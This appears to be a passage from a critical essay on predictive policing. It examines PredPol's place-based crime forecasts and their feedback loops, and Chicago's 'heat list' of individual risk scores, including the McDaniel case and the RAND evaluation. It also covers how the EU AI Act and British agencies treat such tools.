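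The trial doesn't flatly contradict Lum and Isaac, either. It tested forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves, often because their insurer wants a police report. Those crimes are closer to the Northside and Southside case in which the gap closes, while drug arrests are closer to the case in which it never does. Lum and Isaac also compared the algorithm with an estimate of true drug use, whereas the trial compared it with a human analyst.

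The most extensive evidence on what police departments received came from The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo in 2021. They found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server that the Los Angeles police website linked to, and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 law enforcement agencies over nearly three years. The fewer white residents an area had, the more crimes the software predicted there. Many whiter and richer neighbourhoods went years without a prediction, while a few others had more than 11,000. The software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months at Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, compared with 154 for an area four miles north where most residents are white.

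These disparities are large, but they don't by themselves show that the forecasts were wrong. Greenfield writes that poor communities of colour suffer most from crime, so an accurate map would also have more boxes there. MacDonald argued similarly that the company's software mirrored reported crime and directed police to the people most at risk.

His defence depends on the reports coming from victims, but victims report only some crimes, and some groups report more often than others. The Markup cites federal statistics showing that victims reported 40% of violent crimes and under a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims of violence are less likely to report it than black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. This skews the map towards poorer areas, as in the example that settled at 55:45, but police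 prejudice does not cause the skew. Benbouzid thinks the main ethical problem is that the software leaves part of the population out of public protection, rather than police discrimination.

The other problem is that the software's data also included incidents officers found themselves. Elgin's deputy police chief said the algorithm used incidents at Buena Vista, where police made 121 arrests in under three years, along with emergency calls. Some of those arrests were for trespassing, which police are much more likely to notice if they are already there. Four places also used the software to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice. The police chief of one of them, Piscataway in New Jersey, didn't recall receiving that advice.

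The Markup could not show that the forecasts changed what police did. Elgin's deputy chief attributed the heavy police presence at Buena Vista to other programmes. Across 11 cities and more than 270,000 arrests, areas with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates, which suggests that the software mostly sent officers to places they already went. This pattern fits the frozen 60:40 split better than the runaway one, and it fits Greenfield's remark, in the passage on Goodreads, that such technologies reproduce "more of the same".

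In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders calculated that their algorithm would have targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones, and they acknowledged that forecasts like theirs could create a feedback loop. They designed a version that spread the boxes more evenly. It was less accurate when they checked it against later crime reports, though those reports could be skewed in the same way. The company didn't adopt it, and MacDonald said it would have taken protection away from the neighbourhoods with the most victims. A competitor, HunchLab, did try to even out its predictions. In his essay, Greenfield summarises Ferguson as saying that such tools are "invariably racist in practice", but "invariably" is too strong when vendors can choose which crimes to predict, which inputs to use and what correction to apply.

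### After PredPol

The Los Angeles police, PredPol's most important customer, dropped its software in April 2020, citing the financial strain of the pandemic. The department's inspector general had already found the records too patchy to show whether the software worked. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020. In March 2021 PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and Marciniak says it began to promote patrol management as its main feature.

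The software's poor accuracy was also becoming an embarrassment. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. The Los Angeles trial used an easier test, which measured how much of all crime fell inside the boxes. Matching individual predictions is harder because burglary is rare in any one small box. Even just after two break-ins, the expected rate on the quiet street in the earlier table is only about one burglary every 23 days. Still, a success rate under half a percent is a poor reason to send out a patrol car.

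Geolitica began closing down in late 2023. Ferguson, in *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, lists it as winding down in 2024, but notes that Resource Router, the successor to HunchLab, was still running under its new owner, SoundThinking. SoundThinking also took on Geolitica's engineers. Ferguson recommends excluding crimes that police discover themselves from the data, which is consistent with the Northside and Southside arithmetic.

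Risk terrain modelling, another approach that has survived, scores places by physical features that attract crime. Its designers often propose changing the place, for example by improving the lighting, instead of sending police, and a biased map does less harm when used this way. In the essay, Greenfield is warmest about this side of Ferguson's book, the idea that finding a risk doesn't have to lead to a patrol.

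Place-based forecasting is still fairly common in Europe. La Quadrature du Net (2024), a French digital rights group, listed risk terrain modelling at the Paris police prefecture, a system called PAVED at the national gendarmerie and others in municipal forces. La Quadrature du Net (2025) later warned of feedback loops and called for a ban. In Britain, Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 police forces that had used geographic crime prediction. Marciniak's interviews suggest that this count overstates the technology's importance, since many British trials helped the career of the officer in charge but never got past the prototype.

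The European Union's AI Act has banned some forecasts about individual people since February 2025, but it doesn't ban forecasts about places. In August 2025, the British government announced that it wanted to have a real-time map by 2030 that predicts where crime will happen across England and Wales. Neither Britain nor the United States keeps a complete public register of the police forces that use such software, so nobody has a reliable count for 2026.

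## Risk scores for individual people

In the introduction to *Radical Technologies*, a location error causes a database to record tourists at a Paris supermarket when they were somewhere else. Software then recommends the shop to other tourists, some of them go there, and its sales rise. As a result, the supermarket becomes something like a tourist attraction, which it wasn't before the error.

In Greenfield's view, an inference is only a guess until somebody acts on it, and from then on it is treated as a fact. He told Lawrence that people's data will yield "actionable inferences" whether or not they choose to take part, and that these will affect how networked systems respond to them. The word "actionable" matters because a wrong guess does little harm if nobody uses it. Centro Machiavelli highlights a passage of the book about this harm, in which unaccountable intermediaries hold detailed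 dossiers on people and use them to decide which opportunities to offer or withhold.

Acting on a wrong inference can make it true, as it did for the supermarket. It can also hide the mistake. If a bank refuses a reliable borrower, its records will never show that the borrower would have repaid.

The book applies the idea to people as well as shops. Fox mentions that it discusses a Chinese points system meant to control citizens' access to nearly all social goods, and software that could forecast who will commit a crime. Chicago is a good place to test the argument because journalists, outside researchers and the city's inspector general have all examined how police there used their scores.

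### How Chicago scored people

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people who it thought were at high risk of gun violence. The list was officially named the Strategic Subject List, but most people called it the "heat list". Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind it. They took the idea from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that shootings cluster in small social networks.

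*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which had two inputs. Suppose police arrested Adam and Ben together, and Ben was later murdered. Adam then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police also arrested Carl with Adam, but never with Ben, Carl has a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated the person's chance of being murdered. The estimated risk rose faster with each extra link. For people with many links, it was thousands of times the general public's risk. The researchers didn't trust estimates that high, so they capped the score at "500+".

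Neither input recorded violence by the person being scored, and the model estimated that person's risk of being killed, not of killing someone. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers plus everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters officials added and removed names by hand, using their own intelligence. The people on the final lists were 96% male and 77% black, with an average age under 23 and an average of about 19 past arrests. The wider pool of arrestees with links to a homicide victim was also about 77% black, so any racial skew came mostly from the arrest records.

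Later versions dropped the links. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the fifth version as age at latest arrest, times shot, times assaulted, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising. The department kept the formula secret, but after the city published the scores without names, The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated the weight of each input by fitting a weighted sum to the data. Each extra decade of age lowered the score, which ran from 0 to 500, by about 40 points. Having been shot or assaulted raised it much more than an arrest for drugs or weapons did, and gang membership had little effect.

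The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, about 400,000 people in a city of 2.7 million. This could include someone arrested for speeding. Police databases had no identification number for victims, so a person who had been shot but never arrested could not have a score. It was never clear who counted as being "on the list", and Upturn (2017), an American group that studies technology and justice, asked whether it held 426, 1,400 or 30,000 people.

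### The visit to Robert McDaniel

One of the first people on the list was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old from the Austin neighbourhood on Chicago's West Side. Jeremy Gorner of the *Chicago Tribune* told his story in *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013). A police commander, Barbara West, came to McDaniel's home unannounced and told him to commit no more crimes or face the consequences. She said she had a folder on him at her office and knew his best friend had been killed the year before. McDaniel had several arrests for minor offences but only one conviction, for a misdemeanour.

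The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) adds that the commander's party at McDaniel's door consisted of two uniformed officers, a neighbour who was working with the police, and another man. According to Techdirt's summary of the report, *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, people in the neighbourhood took McDaniel for an informer, and attackers shot him twice.

If the visit led to the shootings, this is a much worse version of the supermarket example. Police acted on a guess that McDaniel would be involved in a shooting, and their visit would have made it true. A statistician checking the list would then have counted him as a correct prediction. But it's hard to be sure the visit was the cause, because somebody had already murdered his best friend and he was in real danger before the police came.

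### A good forecast that is usually wrong

According to Centro Machiavelli, Greenfield warns that predictive policing will produce many false positives, people wrongly marked as future criminals. This will happen even if the forecast is good. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will be involved in a shooting next year, and the police draw up a list of 1,000 people that includes 50 of them and 950 false positives.

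| | Involved in a shooting | Not involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Not on the list | 50 | 98,950 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A resident picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being involved, while a person on the list has a 5% chance. The list is therefore 50 times better than chance, but about 95% of the people on it are not involved. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the list classifies about 99% of residents correctly, and a list with no names on it would classify 99.9% correctly.

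The first heat list did about this well. In the year after it came out, 29 of the 426 people on it (6.8%) were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. Although people on the list were murdered at more than 200 times the rate of residents without a criminal record, only three of them (0.7%) were among the city's 405 homicide victims.

Later versions were more accurate for people with the highest scores. The Times found that over a third of people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. That's impressive for such a rare event, though nearly two thirds weren't involved.

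The police preferred a different statistic, that 80% of the 51 people shot over one weekend in May 2016 were on the list. Ferguson (2017), in *Beyond Data-Driven Policing*, calls the list "tragically accurate" for this reason. He also says it contained 1,400 young men, but the two figures are very unlikely to describe the same list. The Times found that the 1,400 highest scorers accounted for less than 20% of the year's gun violence. The 80% makes more sense if it refers to all 400,000 people with scores, and then it isn't impressive. Saunders and colleagues found that 79% of Chicago's homicide victims in 2013–14 had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a police record would have done about as well without an algorithm. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) also objected that the department's statistics didn't show how far anyone was from preventing the crimes.

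In defense of risk scores, a 5% risk isn't a false statement about somebody who turns out to be fine, any more than a 5% chance of rain is false on a dry day. An institution makes an error when it turns the 5% into a category, such as "on the heat list", and treats everybody in it alike. How much that matters depends on the treatment. The 950 of 1,000 people who were never going to be involved in a shooting lose nothing if the city offers everyone on the list a job, but they lose quite a lot if it sends police to warn them or charges them more heavily the next time they are arrested.

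### What police did with the scores

Chicago's "custom notification" programme combined offers of help with warnings. A senior officer, a social worker and a community member, perhaps a football coach or a pastor, visited people at home. The visitors could connect them to social services, but they also delivered a letter setting out what police knew about the person and what sentence a future crime might bring. The inspector general found that people who received these notifications could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had no convictions.

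Scores could also help commanders choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote the scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could read them. The Times reported that police had used the scores to guide large-scale roundups.

Saunders and colleagues at RAND, the think tank behind the New York fire-station study, tested whether the first list reduced violence. The department wouldn't choose people at random, so they built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had links to a homicide victim but weren't on the list. They used each person's age, record, links and score to estimate *p*, the probability that someone like that would be listed, and then gave each person a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*). Someone with an 80% chance of being listed counted as 4 people, and someone with a 20% chance as a quarter of a person. The weighting made the group resemble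 the people on the list, though not perfectly, so they also adjusted for the remaining difference in scores.

People on the list were no less likely to be shot or murdered than the comparison group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out. But the researchers found a similar fall when they repeated the analysis as if the list had appeared in any of the previous six months, so the decline had started before the list came out.

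The one large difference they found was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects when a shooting happened. This is the best evidence in the case for Greenfield's argument, because the model estimated who was likely to be murdered, and officers used its output to decide whom to suspect of shooting people. But the result rests on nine arrests, and some of those may have been of the right person. The researchers thought the list might have improved justice by helping police identify more perpetrators.

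The police disputed the study's conclusion that the pilot hadn't reduced gun violence, and said when the study came out that they were already using version five. The inspector general later found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score. Some records listed people as committing crimes after their deaths.

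Two officers' beliefs about the scores were less accurate than the scores themselves. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer told the inspector general that everyone with a score was in a gang. Nothing in the model supports either claim. A score meant that a person had been arrested in the last four years, and it gave a rough estimate of their risk.

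The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. When it announced the decision that August, it still hadn't received the model from the university, so for years it had acted on scores it couldn't have calculated itself.

New Orleans tried something similar, with more emphasis on helping people. Ferguson reports that analysts using software from the company Palantir identified 2,916 residents as the most likely homicide victims. The city funded 29 programmes, including mediators, job training and mental health care, and homicides fell by 21.9% between 2011 and 2014. Nobody can tell from this how much the forecasts contributed, because the city also indicted 110 gang members and there was no comparison group.

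### Whether officers obey

Greenfield's argument can make institutions sound more obedient than they are. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations by Chicago commanders at meetings where headquarters was supposed to hold them to account for the list. Nobody mentioned the list in over two thirds of the presentations. Commanders had no real instructions about what to do with the names. Some sent officers to people's homes, while others told officers to make contact if they noticed somebody on the list. The researchers wondered whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

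Officers elsewhere have been sceptical too. Ajay Sandhu and Peter Fussey, in *The 'uberization of policing'?* (2021), interviewed people in British police organisations that were designing and testing predictive software. Many officers knew about the errors and biases in the data, and a few were reluctant to use the forecasts. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin found in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021) that police and court staff in the United States resisted predictive tools, sometimes by stalling or obscuring the data.

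An inference doesn't acquire authority just by coming out of a computer, but a score can do damage even if officers don't believe in it. If a directive allows harsher charges for people who have had a notification, a prosecutor can follow it while thinking the model is nonsense. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had its own list of people it considered likely to offend, and made checking on them part of deputies' work. The Markup reports that deputies made more than 12,500 checks. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, and many of those minors had only one or two arrests.

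In *Prophecy* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a stronger claim than Greenfield's, that predictions about people act as commands. On this view, a forecast that someone will default on a loan is in effect an instruction to refuse the loan. The visit to McDaniel fits this view well, since the commander delivered the forecast and the order together, but most of Chicago's commanders had the same forecasts and did very little. Véliz's account also makes it harder to say what is wrong with a bad forecast, because a command can be unjust but not inaccurate. The Times could show that the police had exaggerated only because the scores were claims that somebody could check. I think Greenfield's version is better here, because it places the authority with the institution that decides to act.

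### The European ban and the tools still in use

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. The act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction.

The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also doesn't cover forecasts of who will become a victim. A European police force that wanted a heat list could point out that its officers edit the names by hand, as Chicago's did, and that the model predicts who will be shot. A court might not accept either argument,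 but neither is unreasonable. The act classes other systems for assessing a person's risk of offending as "high-risk", so they are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The ban doesn't apply to police in Britain, where Amnesty counted 11 forces that had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour, about a third as many as had used them to predict where crime would happen. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales also use a system called OASys to score people's risk of reoffending. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people already known to the authorities might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research, though Chicago's list also began as a pilot with a research grant.
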